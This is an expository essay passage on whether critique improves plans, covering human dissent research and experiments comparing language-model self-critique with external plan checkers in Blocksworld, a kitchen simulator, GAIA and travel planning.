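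One objection to Nemeth is that a manager can't order someone to disagree sincerely. The Business Standard extract partly answers this, since a manager can ask people for their views before the discussion and form a group whose members already favour different solutions. But this only works if somebody disagrees. A team that unanimously supports a bad plan most needs a dissenter, but can't appoint a sincere one from among its members. It can bring in an outsider who might honestly dislike the plan, or assign someone to be a devil's advocate. A developer who casts a language model as a devil's advocate is also assigning a role, although the model's planner may not react to the label as people do.

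### When dissent brings out new information

Dissent can change how people think about facts they already share, and it can also bring out facts that only one of them knows. Suppose three managers at the bicycle maker all know that closing the shops would save rent and that a website would reach more towns. Each also knows something the others don't. Ana knows how much returns cost, Ben knows that repairs bring in a third of the shops' profit, and Chloe knows that the delivery firm is about to raise its prices. Each manager sees two reasons to close the shops and one to keep them, so all three favour closing. If they pooled what they knew, they would see two reasons to close the shops and three to keep them.

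Psychologists call this a hidden profile because the best option is hidden from each member until the group combines its information. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) note in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* that groups usually neglect facts that only one member knows and are very likely to choose the wrong option.

Researchers took a while to establish that dissent helps groups. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in their influential 1985 hidden-profile experiment. In some later studies, the dissenting member had received all the information, so the group might have gained from that member's extra knowledge rather than from the dissent.

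In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with disagreement found the right candidate significantly more often, even when none of their members had preferred that candidate. A dissenter who is wrong can therefore still help, presumably because the others have to explain their preferences and mention more facts. Klocke (2007) notes that the groups in this experiment that introduced and repeated more information were more likely to solve the problem, but that members also have to understand a fact before it can affect the decision. A critic who gets a fact mentioned only once may therefore not achieve much.

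This mechanism depends on members knowing different things. If Ana, Ben and Chloe knew only what was in the same briefing, an argument might make them weigh the repair profits more carefully, but it couldn't reveal a price rise that none of them had heard about. Self-critique by a model has the same limit because the planner and the critic have the same facts, though the critic can still notice a consequence that the planner overlooked.

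### What the experiments measured

Most of these comparisons depend on judges' ratings of assumptions and recommendations. Ratings are sensible when a case has no known answer, but they may overstate the benefits of the conflict methods. A group that has just defended its plan against critics has practised answering objections, and a management lecturer who reads the plan may raise the same ones. The group's report could therefore become more convincing even if the plan is no more likely to work.

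People also can't reliably tell whether criticism has helped them. In another of Cosier's experiments, 84 MBA students made predictions after receiving advice that either conflicted or largely agreed. They found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it didn't make their predictions more accurate.

Some researchers used firmer outcomes. The students in Cosier's simulated shop earned profits. Simko's undergraduates, MBA students and managers ran companies in a computer game that tracked return on investment and cost per unit, and dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus there. But a simulated market follows its designers' rules, so it can't produce the surprises that ruin many real plans. Hidden-profile tasks have a correct answer, but that answer is a choice between options, not a prediction of what will go wrong. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes a study by Sniezek in which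 groups forecast sales, which could later be checked. In the study's version of the dialectic technique, members thought of reasons why the actual figure might differ from the group's average forecast. That is close to generating failure hypotheses, although a forecast is much simpler than a plan.

None of these measures counts the objections that came true. To do that, researchers would have to record every objection, wait while the company carried out its plan, and then check which of the predicted failures occurred. Even then, an objection is hard to judge if the company changed its plan because of it. If the bicycle maker keeps three shops because a critic warned about returns, and returns turn out to be low, the critic may have prevented a failure or raised a false alarm, and the company could have found out which only by closing the shops.

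## The view that a model can find the faults in its own plans

Researchers can test a model's objections more directly than a company can test its team's. They can run the model's original plan in a simulator, count what goes wrong, and then run the version the model wrote after criticising the original. In the most favourable of these experiments, a model repaired most of its faulty plans without outside feedback.

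### Why checking can be easier than planning

To stack blocks into a particular tower, a model has to order its moves so that no early move gets in the way of a later one. To check whether it can pick up a block from the table, it only needs to know that the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that writing a solution means finding a chain of steps that hold together, while checking one means judging whether each step is valid. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this difference to the one between recall and recognition in human memory.

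A model may know every relevant rule and still break one when it writes a plan of twenty moves. When it checks the moves one at a time, it applies the same knowledge to an easier question. This answers the objection to self-critique that a model would have avoided any fault it knew about.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some direct evidence for this view. It had three models check their own solutions to difficult maths problems, and compared their verdicts on each step with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures, so a higher score for checking means that more than half of the steps the model flagged were wrong.

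Models can also check plans against stated rules. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked two models whether plans from PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems, were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time and GPT-4o 80.37%. GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly false alarms, and it rejected about a third of the valid plans. The researchers also had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal language for a separate program to check, a method that depends on the translation being correct. This was less accurate, at 95.89%, and in a further 7% of cases the translation gave no usable verdict.

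But GPT-5 was judging plans from a dataset, not its own, and it didn't have to say what was wrong with them. The result shows that a recent model has the skill that self-critique requires, but not that it will use this skill on a plan it has just written and may have misunderstood.

Step-by-step checking also works best when someone has written down the rules. In the file move, every step passes such a check, and the model finds the fault only if its review also covers what the staff are doing overnight.

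Models are often poor at choosing what to ask. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting, in tasks such as pushing boxes to a target or crossing a frozen lake. Some models used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases, and models often misused its predictions. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most did slightly worse on average with the copy than without it. The copy's predictions were accurate, so the models were held back by how they decided when to look ahead and what to do with the results.

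### From general feedback to checking every action

Early self-critique methods asked for feedback in fairly general terms. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had the same model draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, such as writing dialogue and making code easier to read. But in maths they rose by at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain in maths exceeded 5 points, so the main difficulty was noticing the error.

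In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) moved the criticism to before each action. Their method, anticipatory reflection, asked a GPT-4 agent what it should do next if the action it had just chosen was wrong. The agent completed 23.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, compared with 22.7% for a method that searched through possible actions and 19.8% for one that only planned and acted. The agent never had to explain why its first choice might be wrong, so it produced a backup action rather than a failure hypothesis. A backup action is useful when the agent can undo its first choice, such as by going back to the previous web page, but not when the first choice is irreversible, such as deleting files.

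Bohnet and colleagues replaced these general questions with a fixed procedure. They wanted to overturn earlier negative results, such as GPT-4's poor record at judging its own block-stacking plans. Their method has four steps:

1. **Plan.** The model receives the rules of the task, some solved examples and a new problem, and writes a plan.
2. **Check.** In a separate prompt, the same model goes through the plan one action at a time. It looks up the action's preconditions, decides whether they hold, and writes down the state that the action produces. It ends by declaring the plan correct, the plan wrong, or the goal not reached.
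3. **Vote.** In the strongest version, the model writes five such critiques and the majority verdict counts.
4. **Revise.** If the verdict is unfavourable, the model sees the failed plan and the critique, along with any earlier failures, and writes a new plan. The process stops when the critique approves a plan or after ten rounds.

One of the paper's examples starts with block 5 on block 2, block 2 on block 1, block 1 on block 4, and block 3 on the table. The goal is to have block 3 on block 2 and block 2 on block 5, with block 1 still on block 4.

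In its first plan, the model puts block 3 on block 2 and later tries to pick up block 2. According to the critique, this will fail at step 9 because block 3 is in the way. In the second plan, the model tries to remove block 3 first, but it has already put block 5 on top of block 3, and the critique includes this error too. In the third plan, the model reaches the goal after six steps, then tries to pick up block 1 from the table, although block 1 is on block 4.

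Each of these critiques is a good failure hypothesis, since it names the step and the cause. But the critique of the third plan misses the easiest repair, which is to stop after step six. In the plan that the model finally approves, it lifts block 1 off block 4 and puts it straight back. (Above this last critique, the paper prints the first plan again, probably by mistake.)

### Results on blocks, deliveries and mazes

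On problems with three to five blocks, this procedure raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3%. When the program VAL checked the plans instead of the model, accuracy reached 91.5%. Self-critique therefore produced about 95% of the improvement possible with a perfect checker. This is the strongest result in favour of this view.

The other tests involved delivering packages by truck and plane (Logistics) and moving a robot through rooms with locked doors (Mini-Grid). Only the top row of this table includes voting:

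| Test | No critique | Self-critique | VAL as judge | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

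On hard Logistics, which has up to eight packages and four cities, self-critique gained only 14 points. Using VAL's verdicts instead gained only 20, so better criticism would not have helped much. In most of the remaining cases, the model couldn't write a working plan even when VAL correctly rejected every bad one. The critic was a bigger problem on hard Mini-Grid, where self-critique achieved less than a third of the possible gain, and that gain was small enough to be due to chance.

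GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each improved by more than 20 points on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Gemma-2, a smaller open model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. The method seems to need a fairly capable model, because a weak one also makes mistakes when checking its plans.

All these models date from October 2024, and newer ones plan far better without a separate critique. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems modelled on an international planning competition, some with as many as 477 blocks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Problems with five blocks are therefore no longer a good test of whether self-critique is worth having. Corrêa and colleagues didn't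 test whether self-critique would raise Gemini's score.

Some of the gain from self-critique may have come from letting the model reason in writing at all. Bohnet and colleagues told the planner to write only the plan, while the critic wrote out the state after every action. In a smaller comparison with simpler prompts, self-critique added 7 points without written reasoning and 26 with it. GPT-5 and similar models reason at length before they answer, so they may already do some of this checking while they plan.

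The same comparison suggests that the format of the plan matters. When the researchers described the problems in ordinary English instead of a formal planning language, the gain with written reasoning fell from 26 points to 9. Most people who ask a model to criticise a plan will do so in ordinary English.

### Foresight in a simulated kitchen

Checking preconditions misses faults that don't violate any of them. *SIMMER* tests for such faults with 100 cooking tasks, averaging about 27 actions each. The researchers wrote rules for 77 actions and 262 objects, and built a program that carries out each plan and tracks the state of everything in the kitchen. The program records an immediate failure when a step can't run, such as when the agent tries to grab an egg while holding a bowl. After the last step, it checks for latent failures, such as raw or contaminated food and appliances left on.

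In one example, an agent slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step runs, but the program marks the board as contaminated when the chicken touches it and passes the mark on to the vegetables. Washing the board afterwards wouldn't make the salad safe.

The researchers tried two ways of preventing these failures. In self-critique, the model wrote a complete plan, reviewed it once against a checklist and wrote a corrected version. In what they call counterfactual foresight, the model worked out what each step would change before adding it to the plan, and revised the step if it saw a problem. The average number of failures per plan was:

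| Model | Plan alone | Self-critique | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 |

Self-critique made three of the six models worse. The researchers suggest that weaker models can't reason well enough to review a whole plan. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit this explanation well, since it made the fewest mistakes before self-critique. Afterward, 27 of its 100 plans had no failures, up from 17, yet its average number of failures rose. It seems to have repaired some plans and badly damaged others, so a model that plans well evidently won't always be good at revising.

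Foresight lowered the average for every model, but how much it helped the two strongest is uncertain. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort when planning alone and at high effort when using foresight, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extended thinking switched on only for foresight. Their improvements of more than 70% therefore combine the effects of the instructions and of more thinking. The other four models kept the same settings, and their failures fell by between 12% (Qwen) and 56% (DeepSeek).

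For these two models, foresight's advantage over self-critique was also mostly in immediate failures. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.11 latent failures when it planned alone, 0.40 with self-critique and 0.34 with foresight. Claude averaged slightly fewer with self-critique (0.26) than with foresight (0.30). A developer who is mainly worried about latent failures might therefore do about as well with a single review of the finished plan as with foresight.

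*SIMMER* also shows why an agent can't just wait to see what goes wrong. When GPT-5.4 used ReAct, a common method in which it received an update on the kitchen after every action, its immediate failures almost disappeared, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan. The updates gave no sign of these latent failures, and the extra actions the agent took in response to the updates created more chances for contamination.

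### Reviewing a plan against past failures

A kitchen has well-known hazards that a developer can list in advance. For less predictable work, Wang and colleagues take the list from an agent's own record. Their method, PreFlect, is for agents that answer questions by searching the web and reading files. (Other researchers train a separate critic on past failures instead.)

To build the list, they had an agent attempt 100 questions three times each and kept the 32 questions on which it had both succeeded and failed. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the attempts and diagnosed what had gone wrong. After merging 68 diagnoses and discarding one category by hand, the researchers had three types of error:

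- failing to check an answer against every condition in the question
- relying on search snippets or summaries without checking the details
- persisting with a tool that doesn't work

One of the 32 questions asked which character an actor from *Sleepy Hollow* had played in the final six Harry Potter films. In a failed attempt, the agent settled on Richard Griffiths, who appeared in *Sleepy Hollow* but only some of those films. In the successful attempts, it found Michael Gambon, who was in all six.

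Before the agent carries out a new plan, the same model reviews it in a separate conversation, using this list and some of the past failures. If the model finds a serious error, it rewrites the plan. The agent can also ask for a new plan when it gets stuck, and the model reviews that plan too.

The researchers tested this on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. With GPT-4.1, the agent correctly answered 76 of the 165 questions (46.06%) without PreFlect and 96 (58.18%) with it. The total cost rose by about 18%, from $46 to $54, which is fairly cheap for this improvement if it holds up elsewhere.

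At its best, the review produces a specific failure hypothesis. One question was about a symbol in the banner of a website that no longer existed. After 14 steps had led nowhere, the agent planned to retrieve the banner image from a web archive. According to the review, the agent's browsing tool couldn't fetch images, so the agent should read the archived page's source code instead. The agent did so and found the answer. It had already learned from those failed steps, however, so this wasn't pure foresight.

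The review flagged 74.44% of plans. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of these would have failed, so readers can't calculate how many flags were false alarms. The agent without PreFlect got 54% of the questions wrong. If it had written one plan per question, only 54% of plans would have failed, so at least a quarter of the flags would have been false alarms. But the agent often wrote several plans for a question, probably more when the question was going badly, so the true share could be lower.

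The types of error also raise doubt about whether the review predicts faults in particular plans. About 65% of the errors it found were failures to check every condition in the question, and another 33% were poor choices of tool. A critic could make the first objection to almost any short research plan. The objection may still be useful, because a reminder to check every condition adds little work and rarely breaks a sound plan, but it would then be more like a standing instruction than a prediction. The researchers could test whether the review predicts failures by running the flagged plans unchanged and counting how many fail.

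### How much of the gain comes from unaided foresight

A model's foresight is unaided if it finds a fault from the task and the plan alone, without being given the rules, a list of hazards or a record of past failures. All three methods were tested with parts removed to see what each part contributed, and the results give a rough idea of how much a model can do unaided.

Bohnet and colleagues did this with 1,000 problems of three to seven blocks. Accuracy before any critique was between 55% and 57% in each case:

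| What the critique prompt contained | Accuracy after ten rounds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| A request to verify the plan with written reasoning | 57.5% | 1.4 |
| A request to verify each action | 64.0% | 8.8 |
| The same, with the three-part procedure for each action | 74.4% | 18.4 |
| The same, with the rules of Blocksworld | 79.5% | 23.8 |
| The same, with eight worked critiques | 79.7% | 23.5 |
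| The same, with five votes | 84.6% | 27.5 |

Asking the model to verify its plan produced only 5% of the full gain. Telling it how to check produced about two thirds, even though the instructions said nothing about blocks. This is encouraging for self-critique because developers can reuse the same instructions for other tasks.

The rules added only about 5 points, but that probably understates their importance, because Blocksworld is a very common test problem and the model probably learned its rules in training. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognise Blocksworld even after they replaced every name with a random string. On an unfamiliar task, a critic without the rules would have to guess them.

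The researchers had used VAL to make sure the verdicts in the worked critiques were right, which gave the model some outside help. The critiques added almost nothing, though, so the method doesn't depend on that help. Voting added about 5 points, and two votes worked as well as five. A tie counts against the plan, so with two votes a single objection is enough to reject it. This strictness suits a critic that often misses faults but rarely raises false alarms.

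*SIMMER* split its foresight instructions into two parts and tested each with GPT-5.4. Tracking the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures from 1.75 per plan to 0.69, but latent failures rose slightly, to 1.13. Safety checks halved latent failures, to 0.55, but barely changed immediate ones.

The safety checks named the failures the program checked for. The foresight prompt listed unwashed hands, uncooked eggs, and using the same cutting board for raw protein and vegetables without cleaning it. The self-critique checklist listed raw meat, unwashed vegetables and stoves left on. The prompt for planning alone didn't mention food safety. The safety prompts surely reminded GPT-5.4 of things it had already learned, such as that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board. But when it tracked the state of the kitchen without the reminder, it didn't avoid more of these hazards.

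A reminder can also reduce failures without any critique. When the researchers showed GPT-5.4 examples of latent failures before it planned, total failures fell to 1.70 per plan, almost as low as the 1.62 with self-critique. Self-critique left fewer latent failures (0.40 against 0.64), so reviewing the plan probably helps beyond what the reminder does.

PreFlect without its list of errors answered 83 GAIA questions correctly (50.30%), compared with 76 for the original agent and 96 for the full method. So 13 of the full method's 20 extra correct answers depended on the list. Unaided criticism contributed at most the other seven, because this version could still replan when it got stuck. A difference of seven questions in a single run could also be due to chance. With the list but no replanning, the agent answered 85 questions correctly. The researchers didn't test a version without both the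 list and replanning, which would have isolated the effect of unaided criticism.

Unaided foresight accounts for about a twentieth of the gain in Blocksworld if the model receives only a general request, and at most about a third of the gain in PreFlect. In the kitchen, careful tracking produced most of the reduction in immediate failures, although the prompt had already supplied the preconditions of every action. Tracking produced none of the reduction in latent failures. The Blocksworld results come from a 2024 model and the PreFlect results from GPT-4.1, so newer models may need less help.

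The methods remain just as useful to a developer who already knows the common hazards and wants the model to remember them. But people often ask for failure hypotheses because they are worried about hazards they haven't thought of. To test whether a model can find such hazards, researchers could leave some out of the prompt. In *SIMMER*, for example, they could warn the model about unwashed hands, say nothing about cutting boards, and count how often it washes the board anyway.

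## The view that only an outside checker can be relied on

Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and others at Arizona State University have argued since 2023 that a model's approval is no reason to carry out a plan. In their view, a model may propose plans and suggest what is wrong with them, but nobody should use a plan until a sound checker has approved it. A checker is sound if it never approves a plan that breaks its rules. A better model critic makes fewer mistakes, but it could still approve such a plan.

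Checking a plan may well be easier than making one, but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this only matters for a system that works out its solutions. They think models mostly do something closer to retrieval, producing text that resembles their training data. If so, there is no particular reason to expect a model that has seen many correct plans but few corrected ones to be good at criticism.

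LLM-Modulo is a proposed loop in which a model writes a plan and a set of critics tests it. If any critic finds a problem, a program collects the problems and sends them back to the model, which tries again. "Hard" critics, such as VAL or a simulator, check whether the plan is correct. "Soft" critics, which may be models, judge matters such as style or the user's preferences. The loop releases only plans that pass every hard critic, so the user gets no plan if the model never writes one that does.

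People help write the rules once for each kind of task and fill in missing details once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself, partly because someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

### The 2023 Blocksworld experiment

The best-known evidence for this view comes from a test of GPT-4 on 100 block-stacking problems. It solved 40 with a single attempt and no critique, 55 when it critiqued its own plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when VAL, an external plan checker, checked them instead. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that even the gain from 40 to 55 may come from having more attempts.

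GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 final plans correctly but approved 38 of the 45 bad ones, or 84%. Of all the plans it approved, 41% were bad.

Stopping at the first approval can greatly inflate that 84%. Suppose a critic approves one bad plan in five, and the planner can't solve the problem. The critic then has a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of approving a bad plan within 15 rounds. Almost every bad plan in the final count will be one the critic approved, even though it rejects 80% of the bad plans it sees.

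GPT-4's real rate may not have been far from this. For *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, the Arizona State team asked it to judge 500 Blocksworld plans separately, and it passed 64 of the 345 bad ones, or 19%. (The printed results leave 53 of the 500 verdicts unexplained. If all of these were missed failures, the rate would be 34%, which is still far below 84%.)

But the same arithmetic also supports the sceptics, because a loop that runs until the critic approves will sometimes end with a bad plan that the critic can't fault, and each extra round makes this more likely. Even much better critics have this problem. The percentages that Ramani and colleagues report for GPT-5 imply that it approved about one in 200 invalid plans. If its verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 15 bad plans would be about 7%. This estimate is rough,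 since it seems to rest on a single missed failure. With a sound checker, extra rounds take more time and money but can't let a bad plan through.

### Judging plans, writing criticism and using it

The 2024 experiments also covered two puzzles and a "Mystery" version of Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the model uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but disguises the names of the actions and conditions. Each task had 100 problems.

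The researchers compared self-critique with several uses of a sound checker. In some runs, the checker's feedback to GPT-4 was only that its answer was wrong, and in others it included the first error. In "fresh attempts", GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, with no criticism or record of past failures, until an answer passed the check or the attempts ran out.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Checker: "wrong" | Checker: first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
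|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique made results worse on every task except ordinary Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and often ended with wrong ones. The opposite happened in 2023, when nearly all of its errors were failures it had missed.

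GPT-4's written criticism was also unreliable. It reported problems with links that weren't in the network, and was often wrong about whether an action's preconditions held. In one test on Game of 24, every expression equaled 24. GPT-4 calculated 81.6% of them correctly but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes calculated 24 and still rejected the expression.

The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the criticism matters much less. The puzzles support this reasonably well, although 25 fresh attempts is a generous comparison with 15 rounds of feedback. (The researchers allowed more because fresh attempts use shorter prompts.)

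The Blocksworld results don't support it. When VAL's feedback included the first action that would fail and its unmet preconditions, GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems, compared with 60% when the feedback was only that the plan was wrong and 72% with 25 fresh attempts. This detailed feedback was more like a failure hypothesis than any other feedback in these experiments. The 2023 experiment found a smaller difference, 86% against 74%, but with only 50 problems in each condition.

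Later work on training supports the same conclusion. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trained the open model Llama-3 to reason about preconditions and effects. Training with detailed feedback beat training with right-or-wrong feedback by 5 percentage points in Blocksworld, 7 in Logistics and 15 in Mystery Blocksworld. So accurate criticism can help a lot, and GPT-4's main problem was that it couldn't provide accurate criticism.

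### Changing right answers to wrong ones

A critic without an outside checker can also damage correct work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and revise their answers to maths and common-sense questions. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options often looked somewhat relevant, and asking the model to find problems seems to have pushed it towards them.

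Earlier researchers had reported large gains on the same questions, but they had used the answer key to stop the model from revising as soon as its answer was right. When Huang and colleagues did this too, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7%. An answer key used this way is a perfect checker. It prevents the model from revising a correct answer, but it can't improve the model's criticism.

Huang and colleagues also object to how researchers measure the benefits of critique. Critique uses extra computation, which could be used for something else. In one test, copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's answers and scored 83.0% with nine responses per question, while a majority vote among nine answers scored 88.2%. The critique prompt may also contain instructions that the first prompt left out. On a writing task, a better first prompt scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

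The first objection applies to Bohnet and colleagues, whose strongest version made about 14 model calls per problem, while their baseline made one. But the extra calls alone probably don't explain their result. In the 2024 Blocksworld experiment, choosing the most common of 15 plans raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 40% to 42%.

### Why the later Blocksworld result was better

GPT-4's self-critique achieved 31% of the improvement that VAL made possible in 2023. Gemini 1.5 Pro's achieved 95% on problems of the same size in the later study. The set-ups differed in several ways:

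| | 2023 experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Examples for the planner | 1 | 16 |
| Language of the problems | Ordinary English | Formal planning language |
| Rules in the critique prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for the critic | Verify the plan, feedback in any form | Check each action and write down the new state |
| Worked critiques | None | 8 |
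| Votes per critique | 1 | 5 |
| Accuracy before and after self-critique | 40% → 55% | 49.8% → 89.3% |
| Accuracy with VAL | 88% | 91.5% |

The instructions to check each action are a better explanation for the difference than the rules are, since Gemini's gain almost disappeared without those instructions. Giving the critic the rules can't explain it, because GPT-4 had them too. A critic that writes down each new state can judge the twelfth move without having to work out the effect of the first eleven at once.

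Voting helped less. Bohnet and colleagues report a score of 85.5% without it, which already achieves 86% of the improvement possible with VAL. The choice of model mattered more, as GPT-4o rose only from 42.8% to 64.2% with similar step-by-step instructions. The formal language probably helped too, because Gemini gained much less from self-critique in ordinary English. Running GPT-4 with the later prompts would show how much of the improvement came from the instructions rather than the model.

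Results on Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, are a problem for the idea that models only retrieve. Disguising the names shouldn't affect a critic that applies the rules, but should badly affect one that relies on familiar text. With self-critique, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 4% to 0%, while Gemini's rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with the external checker VAL (37.3%). Gemini still wrote far fewer correct plans than in ordinary Blocksworld, so familiar names clearly helped its planning, but its checking evidently didn't depend on them.

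So the claim that models can't verify plans was too strong. The argument about guarantees is stronger. On the 600 ordinary problems, self-critique left about 64 wrong plans and VAL left about 51, but VAL had rejected all 51, so a user would know not to carry them out. The model's most common error as a critic was to approve a bad plan, and a user couldn't tell those plans from the good ones.

### Reasoning models and the sceptics' replies

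The sceptics soon tested models that reason at length before answering. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, but only 23.6% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps. When a sound checker reviewed its plans and it could try again, it solved 98.2% of these within seven rounds, and the cost rose from $52 to $139.

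A checker therefore added almost nothing on the short problems and a great deal on the long ones, so a better planner doesn't necessarily make a checker less useful. A better planner can produce more good plans for the checker to find, and people will also give it harder problems. The results don't show how o1-preview would have done with self-critique, or how much of its gain came from the feedback rather than the extra attempts.

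The same researchers gave o1-preview 100 problems that no plan could solve. It recognised only 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. Noticing that a goal is impossible is one of the most useful criticisms a planner could make.

These results are now two years old, and newer models solve much larger planning problems. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that this progress itself depends on checkers. Developers have a model attempt many artificial problems, use a formal program to verify its final answers, and train it to produce more answers like the correct ones. In their view, this moves the checker from use to training. They still regard models as problematic verifiers.

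This is a fair account of where much of the improvement came from, but it doesn't settle whether a model still needs a checker after training. Someone who learned arithmetic from an answer key can later do sums without one. Still, developers can train this way more easily on mathematics, code and formal planning, where programs can check the answers, than on plans to reorganise a hospital ward. A model's record on block stacking may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would criticise a hospital plan.

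Kambhampati and colleagues also warn against trusting a plan because its reasoning looks sensible. In one experiment, they trained models to solve mazes by writing out search steps before the path. Models trained on steps from different mazes found correct paths about as often as those trained on the right steps. In another experiment, people who couldn't check a model's answers were more likely to accept wrong ones after seeing its reasoning. The paper covers the text a model produces before it answers, which differs from a critique written for a reader. But a fluent review that reports no problems would probably reassure people in the same way, whether or not it was right.

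### Plans that no single program can check

Bohnet and colleagues object that assuming a perfect checker is unrealistic for most planning tasks. Somebody first has to write the rules that the checker applies. *SokoBench* (2026), which tests models on box-pushing puzzles, included a set-up that passed the problem to a conventional planning program. The models only had to describe each puzzle formally, because people had already written and verified the rules of the game.

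When a model writes the formal description, the risk of error moves to the translation. When GPT-5 translated plans for Ramani and colleagues, some translations passed the formal check without fully reflecting what the original plan meant. The checking program worked correctly in these cases, but it checked a slightly different plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues propose using several narrow checkers, each responsible for one kind of fault. They compare this to NASA mission planning, in which people and programs each check a plan from a different perspective. Each can certify only that they found no problems, not that the mission will work.

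Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, built such a panel for travel plans. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400 to spend. The model writes an itinerary that gives the transport, meals, sights and accommodation for each day. One checker makes sure that other programs can read the itinerary. Others then test it for:

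- total cost
- room type
- cuisine
- means of transport
- missing information
- repeated restaurants or attractions
- whether the details of the itinerary are valid

Suppose the first itinerary costs $1,520 and the budget checker rejects it. The model switches to a cheaper place to stay, but that place has a three-night minimum and the traveller needs only two nights, so another checker rejects the new plan. Finding a room that passes both checks may take several rounds, because fixing one fault can easily cause another.

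GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6% with the full panel and up to ten rounds. The weaker GPT-3.5 produced acceptable plans for 5% of the 180 requests with the full panel, 2.8% with only the common-sense checkers, 1.6% with only the checkers for the user's own requirements, and 1.1% with only the format checker. These differences amount to only a few plans, but they fit the expectation that a plan can satisfy some checkers and fail others.

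Stronger planners gain more from the panel. In the sceptics' own tests, reported in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o improved from 8.3% to 23.9% on the same requests, and o1-preview improved from 10% to 65%. On a different set of trips, GPT-4o improved from 3.4% to 40% with three checkers that tested the length of each stay, the available flights, and whether the traveller was in the right city for each event.

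These scores make the method look more complete than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the benchmarks' own grading code as the checkers. Any plan that passed the full panel was bound to count as correct. Passing shows only that a plan has none of the faults the panel tests for, and a real trip can go wrong in other ways. The restaurant may close on Mondays, or the traveller may land too late to collect the keys.

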